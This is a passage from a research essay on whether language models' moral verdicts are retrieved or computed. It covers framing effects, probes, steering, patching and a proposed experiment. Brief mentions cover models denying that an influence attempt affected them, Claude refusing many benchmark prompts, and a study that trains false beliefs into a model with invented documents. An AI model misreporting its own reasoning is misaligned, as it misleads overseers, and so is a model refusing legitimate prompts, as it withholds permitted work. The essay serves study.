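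If models form written conclusions about moral cases, a frightening description of the blackouts at the start of Dana's story could have an effect that a later correction might not undo unless the model evaluated the story again. A loaded question at the end would come too late to alter the conclusion, so it could only change how the model used that conclusion or lead the model to evaluate the case again.

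### Preferences that precede a choice

Research on which tasks a model prefers is closer to the study of judgments that have no agreed answer. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an online research report, tested Gemma 3 27B's preferences among 10,000 tasks, including mathematics problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

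They then presented each task by itself, without asking about preference. A linear probe on activations from halfway through the network, at the start of the model's turn, predicted the utilities. For new tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.86 with utilities fitted to separate choices, and the higher-scoring task was the preferred one in 77% of pairs. The model therefore had information about how much it would favour a task before it had anything to compare the task with.

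Such a probe might only recognise the type of task. If the model prefers mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices without detecting evaluation. To test this, the researchers trained the probe on eleven of twelve topics at a time and used it to predict preferences within the remaining one. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences was still 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe that used a general numerical summary of the task's text. A probe on the same model before its chatbot training reached 0.63, so part of the signal comes from ordinary text prediction.

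Changes in context are a stronger test. When the system prompt described the model as hating cheese or adoring cats, the model's choices about related tasks shifted, and the probe's scores shifted with them (correlation 0.95). A fixed score for each task, stored in the weights, would not have changed, so the model must have computed at least part of the evaluation from the prompt. But a system prompt like "You hate cheese" changes the content, so this is not a framing effect.

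The same probe worked much less well for some invented characters. It predicted the preferences of a practical Midwesterner and a devotee of beauty fairly well (0.74 and 0.73), those of a villain less well (0.38), and those of a sadist not at all (−0.16). So the probe doesn't measure preference in general, at least when it is fit only to the model's default character.

Steering gave weaker results than probing. In 300 pairs of tasks where the model had been undecided, the researchers added the probe's direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. This shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had an average effect close to zero. The direction has some influence on choices, but the report describes the evidence for a causal role as weak.

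*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. It requires an evaluative representation to predict preferences across tasks and contexts, to change when the model's evaluation changes, and to alter choices under steering. It concludes that the direction meets all three criteria.

These results show that the model evaluates a task before it makes a choice, but not that it does so before any framing. Each task is a request in particular words, and the probe reads the activations after the model has processed all of those words and is about to carry out the request. When the researchers asked for ratings of single tasks, steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect, but steering at the start of the model's turn raised or lowered the ratings in two of three formats. The evaluation may therefore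 take effect only as the model prepares to reply.

For Dana's case, the equivalent would be to use a probe at the story's last full stop to predict the verdict. If the prediction succeeded, it would show that the story had made one verdict more likely before any closing question appeared, though telling the story differently could still change the score.

### A model's own earlier answer

Another conclusion a model can read back is its own previous answer in the same conversation. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a "yes" or "no" to one question affects the answer to another in 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, for example whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby.

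Armstrong inserted the first answer instead of letting the model choose it, so the two versions of each conversation differed by exactly one token. The effect on the next question is

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no"

A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the model more likely to give the same word as its second answer. In most of the models, the first answer changed the average probability of "yes" by 6 to 17 percentage points.

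Much of this influence passed through a single direction in the activations, shared by all the topics. Removing that direction across a range of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models with chatbot training. The direction doesn't simply make a model repeat itself, since the coupling in Llama 3.1 8B was positive for only 19% of pairs. Some negative couplings are reasonable, because a person who has just called chess a sport should be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

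In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt reversed the effect. The share of positive couplings was 12% under a prompt to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and 81% for the same questions under a prompt describing a helpful assistant. The attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) that had carried the effect under the survey prompt pushed in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. Armstrong concludes that the model stored its first answer in its activations in the same way under both prompts but read it differently.

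That would be a clear example of wording that changes how a model uses a conclusion without changing the conclusion. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the system prompt comes before everything else and could have affected what the model wrote when it gave the first answer. Armstrong's evidence for stable writing is that the similarity between two questions' directions still predicted their coupling, but those similarities would be the same if every direction had reversed. None of the other five models that Armstrong compared across the two prompts showed such a reversal.

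Removing the direction also changed the model's answers to single questions, with no earlier answer in the conversation. It changed 40% of these answers in Qwen3-1.7B and 34% in Qwen3-4B. Armstrong suggests that the direction carries part of a general tendency to say "yes" or "no". An experimenter who asked both framings of Dana's case in one conversation would therefore be measuring the first answer's influence on the second as well as the framing effect.

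### No traced framing effect on a moral judgment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used interventions to trace a framing effect on a moral judgment to its source. This would require finding where the wording first changes something the verdict depends on, and showing that this change produces the shift. Several studies have done part of this.

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) come closest, though they use political statements instead of moral dilemmas. They asked four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some rewordings changed only the grammar, for example from active to passive, and others reversed the meaning. In the smallest Gemma model, the grammatical changes typically moved ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while repeated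 runs of the same prompt differed by 0.2 to 0.4.

Huang and colleagues tried to find where the shift arises by copying activations from the original statement's run into the reworded one's, always at the last position of the prompt. Copying the output of a middle or late layer restored most of the original rating. But the model produces its answer at the last position, so late activations there should restore the rating wherever the shift began, as they did at the colon in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where copying activations can restore the rating, but did not find the origin of the effect.

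Most of their patching also used rewordings that changed the content. For two of the four models, they patched only rewordings that reversed the meaning, and only where the rating had reversed as it should. Even a grammatical change can add meaning. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that organizers should not be able to request anything else.

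Research on moral judgments has the opposite limitation, because it includes interventions but they don't isolate the wording. Hwang and colleagues reduced framing flips by removing directions linked to temporal and vivid wording. They found that flips emerge late in the network, but they intervened at a single depth and only at the last position, so this finding doesn't identify the source of the flips.

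Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, compared questions about whether an action is acceptable under a stated social rule with questions about whether it is acceptable given its outcomes. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a direction found with a probe separated the two kinds of question and was almost unrelated to whether the correct verdict was permissive. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along this direction shifted the log-odds of "acceptable" by about 1.7 on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two random directions.

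The two kinds of question don't have the same content, since only one of them states a rule. Removing the direction also had almost no selective effect on verdicts, so the models don't seem to depend on it. On newly written questions, the probe identified the type 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of the question. The experiment shows that a direction related to framing can shift a verdict, but it doesn't show that framing normally shifts verdicts through that direction.

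A more thorough set of interventions tests which parts of a model produce moral verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* compares phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child. In each of its 14 models, removing ten attention heads reduced the preference for the better action by a fifth to a quarter. On longer moral scenarios from an existing benchmark, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But comforting and mocking are different acts, so these experiments trace the effect of content rather than framing. The paper also compares prompts with and without the word "morally". With the word, the preference formed in later layers, which shows that wording can affect when a model forms a verdict. This comparison does not trace a change in the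 verdict itself to the word.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose that the vocabulary of a moral question activates features linked to its setting, which can change the verdict even when the morally relevant facts stay the same. They recorded the most active neurons for 54 prompts, including versions of the trolley problem with different switching mechanisms, and found that the descriptions of some of those neurons matched the setting. They did not intervene on the neurons, and they leave it to later experiments to establish whether such features influence the verdict.

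## Controls that separate the explanations

Most experimenters who test commercial models can't change the activations, so they need prompts for which the competing explanations predict different answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how adding one condition can separate two explanations. In earlier experiments, models sometimes detected that a researcher had tampered with their activations. They might have been monitoring their own states, or they might only have detected that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they tampered with the prompt instead. A model that monitored its states should tell the two kinds of tampering apart, but the three open models they tested couldn't do so reliably.

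A shift between two framings needs the same treatment, because noisy keys and frame-dependent computation both predict it.

### Familiar and newly written cases

A model can't have stored a verdict on a case written after its training ended. If its answers to such a case stay the same when the wording changes, it must be computing them or using a stored verdict on a similar case that every wording happens to match. With a dilemma published before training ended, the model may instead be retrieving a stored verdict on that exact case.

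Tests with right answers suggest that familiarity can greatly affect a model's performance. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models classic probability puzzles and disguised versions with the same structure. The models solved nearly all the classics but did more than 20% worse on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise.

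A model may also do worse on a disguised problem because the new version is harder. *VeRA* (2026) allows for this. It gave 16 models fresh versions of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems circulate widely, with new inputs but the same computation. It did the same with less widely used problems that were at least as hard. Accuracy fell 13.2 points more on the AIME problems, and the drop was larger on them for all 16 models. The equivalent for moral dilemmas would be to rewrite famous and obscure cases in the same way and compare how much the model's judgments change.

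*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) comes close to a moral version of this control, and its result shows how the control can fail. One prompt mentioned the trolley problem only by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time, compared with 100% when the prompt described the case in full. The difference probably reflects GPT-4o's willingness to answer more than a switch from recall to computation. In the named version, 69% of responses were refusals or gave no clear answer, and asking whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" raised the share of yes answers to 99% without any description of the case.

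No published study appears to have compared framing effects on matched sets of familiar and new dilemmas. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* used published stories, so it can't show whether familiarity matters. New dilemmas are easy to produce. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), three models wrote 600, and the researchers selected 60. But a model is likely to build its dilemmas from themes common in its training text, so the plots may be less new than the sentences. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) instead restates the trolley problem as a plane crash, which changes the details but keeps the famous structure.

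### Small changes of fact

An experimenter can also keep nearly all the words and change a fact that matters. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the usual logic for mathematics problems, which is that a memorised answer should survive a small edit that changes the meaning but may fail under a paraphrase, while an answer the model works out should change with the edit and survive the paraphrase. The contrast is weaker for judgments, because wording can also affect a computation. But changing the facts still separates exact lookup from computation based only on content, which rewording alone can't do.

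In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran this control on 30 short moral scenarios. They changed a word or two in each, then collected ratings from 374 people and four models on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

| Action | Changed to | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
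| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

Across all the scenarios, ratings changed between the original and altered versions by an average of 2.20 points for people, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, as one would expect if it matched each sentence to the most similar familiar one and ignored the difference.

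The gap probably overstates how much the models missed. Some of the altered scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". People also disagreed widely about many of them, which pulls an average towards zero. A model may also have read "shave" as a typo for "shame", although the instructions warned that odd wording was not an error. The models are old, and stronger ones may do better.

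Models can also overlook changed facts in longer stories that resemble a familiar case. A press release from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, describes a test based on a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. Nothing in the altered case supports that recommendation, so it is unusually direct evidence of a stored judgment.

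A wrong answer to an altered problem is evidence of retrieval only if it matches the original problem's answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, report that ten reasoning models averaged 28% on 158 subtly altered puzzles, but a model can fail a puzzle for many reasons. *ReverseMath* (2026) counts how often models give the original answer to a problem that now asks for something else. They did so more often on older benchmarks, which have had longer to enter training text. In one example, the model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and reasoned back to the original answer of 20. Written reasoning can therefore end in a remembered answer, although a careful person might also suspect a misprint in that problem.

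*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. When the answer stayed the same, only three did significantly worse, so unfamiliar names can't account for most of the decline.

Since a lookup can also respond to changed facts, it helps to change a fact by degrees. If Dana's brother has gone one month, one year, five years or twenty years without a blackout, a computed verdict should move steadily towards favouring silence as the time increases, while a looked-up verdict should move only when the text starts to resemble another familiar case. Human readers need to confirm beforehand that the fact matters, since ignoring an irrelevant detail is not an error.

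A model's consistency is weak evidence of whether it would pass such a test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, checking whether verdicts stay the same when the order of presentation is reversed and whether models find the right moral for 709 fables paired with counterfactual rewrites.

### Wordings at increasing distance from familiar ones

If noisy keys cause the framing sensitivity, answers should become less stable as the wording moves away from the text the model learned. If frame-dependent computation causes it, we should expect no such trend among wordings that emphasise the same considerations. Testing this requires paraphrases that range from common to rare phrasings.

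The trend can be steep for facts that researchers have trained into a model. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models invented facts in one form of sentence, such as "The capital of X is Y", then asked for them in 16 other forms. When only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence, the models retrieved 2% of the facts. With two, three and four matching words, they retrieved 42%, 59% and 97%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which forms worked. Retrieval therefore depended on how closely the last few words matched the training sentence, rather than on how closely the whole text did.

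*User as Engram* (2026) found the same dependence on final words after writing facts directly into a model's weights. When a fact was written in using one phrasing, the model produced it for half of the other phrasings. Writing the fact in using all five phrasings made the model produce it for each of them, but left no new phrasing to test.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades rewordings of reasoning problems by severity. No similar series seems to exist for moral judgments, and one would be harder to build because wordings further from the original also tend to change its meaning. Experimenters also rarely know what a model's training text contained, but the probability that an open model assigns to a question's text is a rough substitute for that information.

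Trouble with odd text does not always indicate lookup. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although the problems and their answers stayed the same and the models still produced complete derivations. Good performance on odd text is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises a famous problem through the distortion could still recall its answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that leading commercial models coped well with distorted versions of AIME problems, apart from Claude, which refused many of the prompts.

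### Frames that point in opposite directions

A frame that favours telling might lower the rate of "tell" answers because any added sentence makes the model more cautious. An experimenter can check this by also testing a matching frame that favours silence. Let p₀ be the rate of "tell" answers without a frame, p₁ the rate when the frame favours telling, and p₂ the rate when it favours silence. The directed effect is (p₁ − p₂)/2, and the effect common to both frames is (p₁ + p₂)/2 − p₀. If p₀ is 60%, p₁ is 55% and p₂ is 45%, the first frame tested alone would seem to have backfired, since the rate fell by 5 points. Testing both frames gives a directed effect of 5 points and a common effect of −10 points.

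*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning, on pairs of prompts whose added text favoured opposite options. The models chose which of two groups to save from death, answered questions from BBQ (a test of social bias), and resolved everyday conflicts from DailyDilemmas. The added text might report a survey, appeal to the user's feelings, tell the model to play a member of one group, or give three examples of earlier choices.

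| | Choosing whom to save | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choices (points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Shift when the same baseline ran again (points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

Sampling noise can't explain shifts of this size. In the most extreme case, a sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do moved DeepSeek from 47% to 2% in one direction and to 95% in the other. Even among conditions that began near 50–50, about 40% on the first two tasks shifted more under pressure in one direction than in the other.

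Most of the backfires came from particular models. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, about three-quarters of its significant effects on those two tasks went in the wrong direction. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about a sample of such choices, the models correctly identified the attempt to influence them in 78% of cases and denied that it had affected them.

Backfires are hard to explain with the simplest kind of noisy key, in which a sentence that recommends saving old people makes "save the old" easier to retrieve. A more elaborate lookup could still produce them. Training may have taught the models to resist pressure to discriminate, and a prompt that pushes for one group may trigger that learned response. When models wrote out their reasoning, backfires often came with remarks about fairness or bias, which is consistent with either a learned response or an objection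 the model reasoned out for that case.

Reasoning reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65% on average when models chose whom to save, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. On both tasks, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples, apparently because the models treated them as evidence of a hidden rule. If an influence grows when a model reasons more, the model is probably using it to compute its judgment.

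Most of these sentences add content, so they are not frames in the strict sense. A survey is evidence about what people think, and a user's stated preference is a request. The study shows that short additions can substantially change moral choices, but it does not show how much rewording alone would change them.

### The frame before or after the case

The model can attend only to earlier text, so a frame can affect how it processes Dana's story only if the frame comes before the story. If a frame works only when placed before the story, it probably acts while the model reads the case, perhaps by changing a conclusion the model records as it reads. If the frame works equally well before and after the story, it must be able to act while the model processes the question or produces the answer.

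In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models four-option reading questions, with the passage either before or after the question and options. Accuracy was 69% with the passage first and 55% with it last. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before it has seen the passage, and has to compare the two when it answers. Models that process text in both directions showed almost no gap.

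Three further tests support this explanation. Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy in the good order by 27 points. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8 of the 15 points lost in the bad order. Step-by-step reasoning halved the gap between the two orders, since the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it.

No published study of moral framing appears to have compared the same frame before and after the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made a different change, moving the instructions into the system prompt. A fair test would put the same sentence, such as "Other people's safety is at stake", in each position and compare it with a neutral sentence of equal length in the same position. A late frame may still have more influence simply because it is closer to the answer, and a model that reasons at length can reread the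 story after seeing the frame in either position.

The result would show where wording affects the computation, but not whether the model retrieved a stored verdict. A model that looks up a verdict using a key formed at the end of the prompt would respond to frames in both positions, and so would a model that weighs considerations at that point.

### Training verdicts in

As a positive control, an experimenter could store verdicts in a model under known wordings and then measure directly how often those verdicts change under new wordings.

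In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, whether a model could retrieve a fact when asked in a new form depended almost entirely on its earlier training. They trained two copies of a small model on identical sentences about the capitals of invented countries. One copy had previously seen other facts in five forms, including questions and commands, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both completed the training sentence almost perfectly. When asked for the capitals in the form of a list entry, which neither had seen, the first copy retrieved 97.7% of them and the second 0%. The second copy still retrieved none after four times as much training on the new facts.

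The second copy still had the facts in its weights. Replacing its activations just before the answer with those from the familiar wording raised its accuracy from 0% to 96%. A model can therefore store a fact and recall it under almost any wording, or only under the familiar one. Commercial chatbots have been trained on requests in many forms, so they should be closer to the first copy.

What the model has stored also affects whether retrieval survives rewording. *Hubble* (2025) planted paraphrased material in the training text of its models. Personal details from paraphrased biographies could still be extracted, but training on paraphrased exam questions did not help the models answer the original questions. Moral dilemmas are more like the exam questions, since they have no name to cue retrieval.

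A model that answers paraphrased questions correctly may still be unable to use what it has stored. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on repeated statements answered recall and paraphrase questions well, but more of the same training did not consistently improve their ability to apply or combine the facts. Training on varied examples nearly closed the gap.

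*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested false beliefs more severely. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents per belief, for instance that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Most of the beliefs affected related tasks and survived four rounds of argument with another model. Varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of one text. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. For example, a model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Beliefs that came only from the prompt were easier to overturn, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that this was still true after training designed to strengthen them.

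Values are more relevant to a model's judgments than facts about capitals or cakes. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that when models were trained in English to show compassion for animals, the effects carried over to other languages. Translation changes the wording, so the value can't depend on particular English phrases. But a general concern for animals contributes to many verdicts, which makes it different from a stored verdict on one case.

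Nobody seems to have run the experiment on verdicts themselves yet. One could write several hundred balanced dilemmas, assign each a verdict by coin toss, and train the model on each dilemma in a single wording. Reasoning can't predict a coin toss, so any agreement above 50% with the assigned verdicts under a new wording must come from retrieval. If the model gave the assigned verdict 80% of the time, it would be retrieving about 60% of the verdicts and matching half of the rest by chance. Testing each dilemma in two frames would then show how often a stored verdict flips. The main weakness is that a few weeks of extra training may not store verdicts the way the original training did.

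### A design with 24,000 calls

Several of these controls fit into one experiment. It could use 200 cases, half published and half new, with the two halves matched on how evenly human readers divide over them. Each case would have two opposed frames, such as one that stresses the danger on the road and one that stresses the promise. Each frame would have six paraphrases, two at each of three distances from common phrasing. In each pair, "yes" would mean telling in one paraphrase and "no" would mean telling in the other, so that the effect of answer form cancels out. With ten samples per prompt, the experiment would take 200 × 2 × 6 × 10 = 24,000 calls.

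For case i, frame j and paraphrase k, the log-odds of the verdict "tell" are

ηᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + xⱼ(β + gᵢ) + hᵢⱼₖ

Here xⱼ is +½ for the first frame and −½ for the second. The model's overall lean is μ, and aᵢ is how far case i departs from it. The average frame effect is β, and gᵢ is how far the effect in case i differs from that average. The term hᵢⱼₖ represents the paraphrase baseline. Each of the ten samples is a random draw with the resulting probability. A multilevel logistic regression estimates β and the variances of aᵢ, gᵢ and hᵢⱼₖ.

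The precision of the average frame effect depends mainly on the number of cases. Measured in probabilities, its standard error is approximately

√[ (G + 2H/P + 2v/(PS)) / N ]

for N cases, P paraphrases per frame and S samples. G is the variance of the frame effect between cases, H the variance between paraphrases, and v the sampling variance of one answer, which is at most 0.25. Suppose the frame effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, and paraphrases vary by 10. Four ways to spend the same 24,000 calls then give quite different results.

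| Cases | Paraphrases per frame | Samples | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 60 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 6 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |

The case is the unit of inference because the goal is to learn how the model would treat untested cases. A thousand more runs of Dana's story would establish how the model responds to that story, but not how it responds to other people's secrets. Treating all 24,000 answers as independent would give an error of about 0.6 points, half the true figure. A thousand cases would be better still, but people would have to write and check them, and two samples per prompt would be too few to learn much about any single case.

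Each case should have new paraphrases. If all 200 cases used the same six templates, any quirk of a template would recur in every case. Templates that differed by 5 points would add an error of 2.9 points, and using more cases would not reduce it.

Changing a fact in every case requires a second set of prompts. Cutting the samples per prompt from ten to five would keep the total within 24,000 calls and raise the error in each set only to 1.5 points. A neutral wording, needed to detect backfires, would add 12,000 calls at ten samples per prompt. The calls should run in random order over the same days, because Himmelreich found that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to one prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

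### Which results would favour which explanation

| Result | Explanation it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| β and the variance of g are near zero, and verdicts ignore changed facts | Exact lookup | Lopsided cases, where no change is large enough to show |
| β and the variance of g are near zero, and verdicts follow changed facts by degrees | Content-only computation | A memory with many similar cases and different verdicts |
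| Paraphrases matter more as they become less familiar, and changed facts matter little | Noisy keys | Distant paraphrases that altered the meaning |
| Verdicts move towards what the frame stresses at every distance, and follow changed facts by degrees | Frame-dependent computation | Words whose associations happen to point the same way |

Noisy keys and frame-dependent computation can both produce a large β and a large variance in g, so neither result is enough by itself to separate the two explanations. They differ in which cases should have a large gᵢ. Before the experiment, readers can rate how strong a reason each frame brings out, and a search of published texts can show whether similar cases have conflicting verdicts. gᵢ should follow the readers' ratings if the computation depends on the frame, and the conflicts if the keys are noisy. With the variances assumed above, noise would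 reduce a true correlation of 0.25 to about 0.20, which a test on 200 cases would detect roughly 80% of the time.

Suppose a model's verdicts on published cases stay the same across framings, while its verdicts on new cases change. The model may have looked up the first group and computed the second, or it may have looked up both and matched the famous cases to stored answers more reliably. Changing the facts of the new cases would help separate these explanations. If the verdicts changed gradually with the facts, computation would be the better explanation for those cases.

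The hardest pattern to interpret is a verdict that changes with both the frame and the facts in cases similar to many the model has memorized. A model that had memorized separate verdicts for one, five and twenty safe years would change its answer gradually as the number of years increased, as would a model that computed its verdict. More prompts of the same kind would not distinguish memory from computation, but swapping activations between prompts might, by showing whether the model represents the risk separately from the verdict.
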